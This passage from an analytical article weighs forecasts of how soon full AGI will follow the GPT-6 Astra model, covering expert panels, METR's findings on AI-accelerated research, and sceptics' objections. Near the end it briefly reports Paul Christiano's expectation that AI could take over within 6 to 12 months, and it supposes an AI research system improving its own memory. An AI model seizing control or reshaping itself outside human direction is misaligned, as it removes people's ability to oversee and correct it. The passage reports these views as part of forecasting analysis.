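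Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on all the results. Chen and colleagues would not change their minds if Astra failed the coffee test, and Gubrud's definition would still exclude it if it passed every written exam. No experiment can show whether AGI should mean matching a typical adult or Einstein, or whether a system counts if its memory is in a notebook.

The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because people often change definitions partway through an argument. Someone may defend the claim that AGI has arrived by pointing to Astra's breadth, which earlier models also had, and then draw conclusions about mass unemployment that would follow only from something like the charter's definition. Marcus's side can do the reverse by showing that Astra can't write a prize-winning novel and concluding that it lacks general intelligence.

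Few if any published definitions imply that AGI arrived in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas holds that it arrived with the first large language models, and Chen and colleagues hold that it was here by February. It had probably not arrived under the definition in OpenAI's charter, and Astra's remaining mistakes with pictures rule it out under Legg's standard for minimal AGI. The definition most likely to fit a September arrival is the "competent" level on Google DeepMind's 2023 grid. Astra may have been the first model to reach that level, but no one has run the tests needed to confirm it.

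Mitchell told Scientific American that some governments' AI policies refer to AGI, so the choice of definition could change how those policies apply. If a law imposed duties on any company that built an AGI, Huang's announcement would not help a judge apply it, because he gave no definition. OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to prefer the charter's strict wording to their president's opinion.

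## How soon full AGI may follow, and the arguments on each side

Most people who argue about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI agree that AI still has gaps and that some are closing, but they disagree about how long the rest will last. If the last gaps close in 2028, proto-AGI will have been a brief stage between chatbots and machines that match people at everything, but if they close in 2050, many people will spend most of their careers working alongside systems that can prove famous theorems but struggle to learn a new job.

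### What each forecast dates

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they predict different events. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives dates for two milestones. The first is when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second is when AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

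The latest dates come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. Kanchwala reported in August that Hassabis had narrowed his forecast to two or three years. According to Digg, Legg gave a provisional estimate in late November, but only for minimal AGI. He gave his estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI in December 2025.

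| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human ones without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: AI does the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI in his sense, including the greatest human achievements | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
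| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Khoja | A score of at least 95% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues | 50% chance by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Panel's experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. This is a large assumption, because the project's own authors are calling for a pause and OpenAI's chief scientist expects voluntary slowdowns to become common.

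The panel's dates have more conditions. The system must beat those professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times what human labour costs. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists, so the date includes the time it would take to persuade them. The median date of 2050 assumes that all this happens before 2100, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (80% × 50%). Based on the panel's other figures, the chance would reach 50% around 2057.

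### Definitions and expectations

Some forecasters date two milestones, and the gap between each forecaster's dates suggests that a stricter definition adds a few years. Legg puts three to six years between his two, and the Metaculus community puts about two and a half between weakly general AI and the first general AI.

*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) argues that most disagreements about AGI dates are about what the word means. Its main evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when they could do every occupation that way. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations. The 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to wording, not a real interval between two events.

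Forecasters who share a definition can disagree by decades. Samotsvety (2023), a group with a strong forecasting record, asked eight people that January when an AI would pass an especially hard Turing test. Judges would try to expose the AI, which would compete with someone from the top 5% in general knowledge who could consult experts. The years by which the eight gave an AI a 50% chance of passing ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041.

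The same is true of the forecasts in the table. The AI Futures Project's definition, beating top experts at virtually everything, is harder to meet than the panel's, beating 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their tasks. If definitions explained the difference between the two forecasts, the panel's date would be earlier, but it is more than 20 years later. The cost limit and the vote could account for a few of those years, and the panel also answered before most of the year's mathematical results. But most of the gap has to come from different expectations about how fast AI will improve and whether progress on tests will carry over to every kind of office work.

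### Forecasts that were too slow

People have repeatedly named something AI could not do, only for a new model to do it a year or two later. Examples include Winograd's pronoun puzzles, unfamiliar games and important new proofs. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
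|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem? | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| How well will AI do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems? | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| How well will AI do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming? | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
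| How much will OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a year? | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than those of most experts but still too low. One of his mistakes was to expect benchmark scores to rise by a similar number of points each year. Early on, it is more accurate to think in multiples, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

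The panel behind the 2050 date made similar errors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. One early success doesn't refute that forecast, but the panel also underestimated progress on shorter-term questions. In the spring of 2026, its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

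These errors are a good reason to move the panel's long-range dates earlier, though we can't infer from them by how much. Most of the questions were about test scores, and Todd found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated AI's scores on every benchmark and still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with that view, since companies don't usually spend $100 billion a year on systems that are good only at tests.

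Forecasts have erred in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the heads of AI companies expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Applying this rule to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would put AGI, as he defines it, between the summer of 2028 and the summer of 2035.

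### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps build better AI, the missing abilities may arrive sooner than past trends suggest. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys.

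The team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Growth in training computation could not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more at first.

The doubling is far from certain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

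Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two figures and estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is what we get if we take 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They then used several methods to estimate when AI researchers would surpass human ones:

- They extended the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth trying. This gave July or September 2027.
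- They extended the speed-up that staff say they get from AI, which gave mid-2028.
- They extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does at each level of automation, which gave late 2027.
- They ran their own model of AI progress many times and kept only the runs in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In these, the median was February 2027.

The results are similar partly because all the methods use METR's assessment or figures from Anthropic and its employees. The group's own model had also just done badly, and the group has not yet worked out why. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave a less than 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November.

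The forecasters have changed their minds quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly moved since, and admitted that nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace programmers. Less than three months later, all the authors expected AI to surpass the best researchers in 2027. They may be right to give METR's findings so much weight, but a forecast that moved this far because of one partly redacted document could move back just as far.

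### What a doubling implies

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. AI progress comes from more training computation and from better methods, and AI researchers mainly affect the methods. If better methods had supplied a share *a* of past progress, then doubling the total by improving methods alone requires methods to improve

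1 + 1/a

times as fast. If *a* is one half, this is 3 times, and if *a* is two thirds, it is 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra thinks researchers may now need to work about 10 times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

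That agreement is encouraging, but the calculation depends heavily on weighting experiments and labour equally. If experiments had two thirds of the weight and labour one third, the range would be 8 to 27 (2³ to 3³) instead of 4 to 9.

Cotra also explains how a speed-up could compound. Suppose progress that used to take a year now takes six months. If each such step doubles the pace again, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and infinitely many steps take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. If each step makes research only a fifth faster, the total is 36 months. If the pace stays at double the old one, progress does not accelerate further. Whether full AGI is one year away or ten therefore depends less on today's speed-up than on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the coming year, but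 it could not observe what happens after that.

### Why the gaps could last

METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which AI was already good at, and skill at those tasks may not extend to others. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) explains that forecasters were disappointed in 2025 because some had expected the new reasoning models' skill at mathematics and code to carry over to everyday work. The models got much better at logic but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at one AI company concluded that AGI was further off than he had thought.

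*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows how widespread that reaction was. Of the forecasters it follows, only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025. After agents had improved, everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Skill has since begun to carry over from one kind of task to another, but slowly. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose much less on Zapier's office workflows than on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Work is also harder to score than games. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If tests miss the remaining weaknesses, scores could keep rising while those weaknesses persist.

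Another argument for a long stage is that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them was too strong. Models have planned their way through games they had never seen, which also requires some generalization, and in autumn 2026 some improved with practice at a board game almost as much as people did. The best models also get nearly all of Google DeepMind's easy questions right, so they are more reliable than they were, though not yet reliable enough. The claim has held up better for data efficiency and learning from video.

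In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott wrote their essay partly in reply to him. They expected ordinary research to close every gap except lasting memory. A year later, their view looks better than his for reasoning and unfamiliar tasks, but it is too early to tell for memory.

Data efficiency is probably the sceptics' best example. By age 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. After that training, a model may need fewer moves than a person to learn a new game, so the extra data does help. But needing so much data is still a problem where little exists. The internet contains millions of worked mathematics problems but few complete records of how someone managed a difficult client over two years.

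How soon full AGI follows could also depend on money and computing hardware. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that if developers increased the reinforcement learning of language models by as large a factor again as they already had, it would use five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Models have improved enormously since then, so developers evidently had other ways to make progress, including better methods. But Ord's point about the limits of adding computation still holds, and Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training computation to slow.

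Chip supply is a further risk because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Samotsvety's forecasters noted in 2023 that their estimates for 2030 depended significantly on whether China would blockade or invade the island. A war there could delay AGI by years even if no new technical obstacle arose.

Even inside an AI company, faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount. A simple version of this argument appears in the discussion of a LessWrong essay by Kwa. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and AI doesn't speed that half up, even instant coding can at most double the output. The calculation is right, but the assumption that AI doesn't speed up the other half looks doubtful for late 2026, because AI now also designs experiments, reads papers and analyses results. Staff probably wouldn't report a twelvefold speed-up if half of their work took as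 long as before, unless they were exaggerating greatly.

### Where the sceptics stand

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People still cite the survey as what experts believe, but it predates nearly everything in the table of forecasts. Later events haven't clearly proved the majority wrong, because developers did more than scale up the models of early 2025. They also changed how they trained them and built harnesses that let the models take notes and work in teams. As with de Freitas's claim about Gato, whether the majority was wrong depends on how much of that counts as scaling.

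Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out too much. He calculates that by the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is similar to all the text used to train a large language model. In late 2025, LeCun left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models.

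Counting raw bytes exaggerates the importance of sight, because most of what we see hardly changes from second to second, and people blind from birth are no less intelligent. But LeCun predicted fairly accurately where language models would be weak, since most of the best models' mistakes on Google DeepMind's easy questions are visual. He was less accurate about reasoning, where models have far exceeded the limits he expected.

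Rich Sutton still holds that an agent must never stop learning, although models with fixed weights have lately improved a good deal by keeping notes. He thinks language models are the wrong way to build AGI, but he doesn't think AGI must be distant. If he is right, a different kind of system could suddenly end the stage of partial generality.

Gary Marcus has changed his tone more than his conclusion. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt predicted the kind of rapid AI progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. He reacted much more warmly to Astra in September 2026, though he still doubted its reliability. He can fairly point out that the mathematical results relied on Lean, which follows explicit logical rules, and that he has recommended combining neural networks with such tools for years.

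In 2024, François Chollet argued that the focus on language models had delayed AGI by years. After reasoning models began to solve his puzzles, he accepted that they could adapt to new problems, and by August 2025 he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five. That is around 2030, closer to Hassabis's date than to the panel's. Chollet still thinks present systems lack part of what makes people intelligent, which is why ARC Prize's next test is of invention.

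The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made one of the clearest reversals. His 2025 essay argued that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both men changed their views after METR's report, so their views are not independent support for its findings.

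### Abilities that arrive one at a time

All these forecasts rest on the assumption that AGI will arrive on a particular date. If abilities reach human level at different times, full AGI arrives when the last one does, and that date need not be significant in any other way.

This also helps to explain why strict definitions lead to later forecasts. Suppose that ten abilities are still missing and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of having all ten by then could be as high as 90% if they depend on the same advances, but it is only 35% (0.9^10) if they are independent. The panel's definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so failure in just one could delay AGI for years while AI did most of the work in the others.

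Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, expects superhuman AI to exist before businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. He points out that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert in a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In Go, a program went from beating its first professional to beating the world's top player in less than two years. Progress was slower in chess, his other example, where a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 but didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

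AI could also use some abilities to gain others. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass human researchers before it surpasses experts at everything else. A system that excelled at AI research but could not remember last week might then find a way to fix its own memory. If so, the proto-AGI period would be brief even if most of the missing abilities needed new ideas. The agents that spent six days on research and produced two rejected papers were far from capable of this, but they used a model now several generations old.

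Brockman also seems to expect AGI to arrive gradually. The AGI Society reports him saying that people may eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with Astra. The date they chose would depend on which ability they used to mark its arrival. A mathematician might choose 2026, while an employer might wait for a system that could learn a job.
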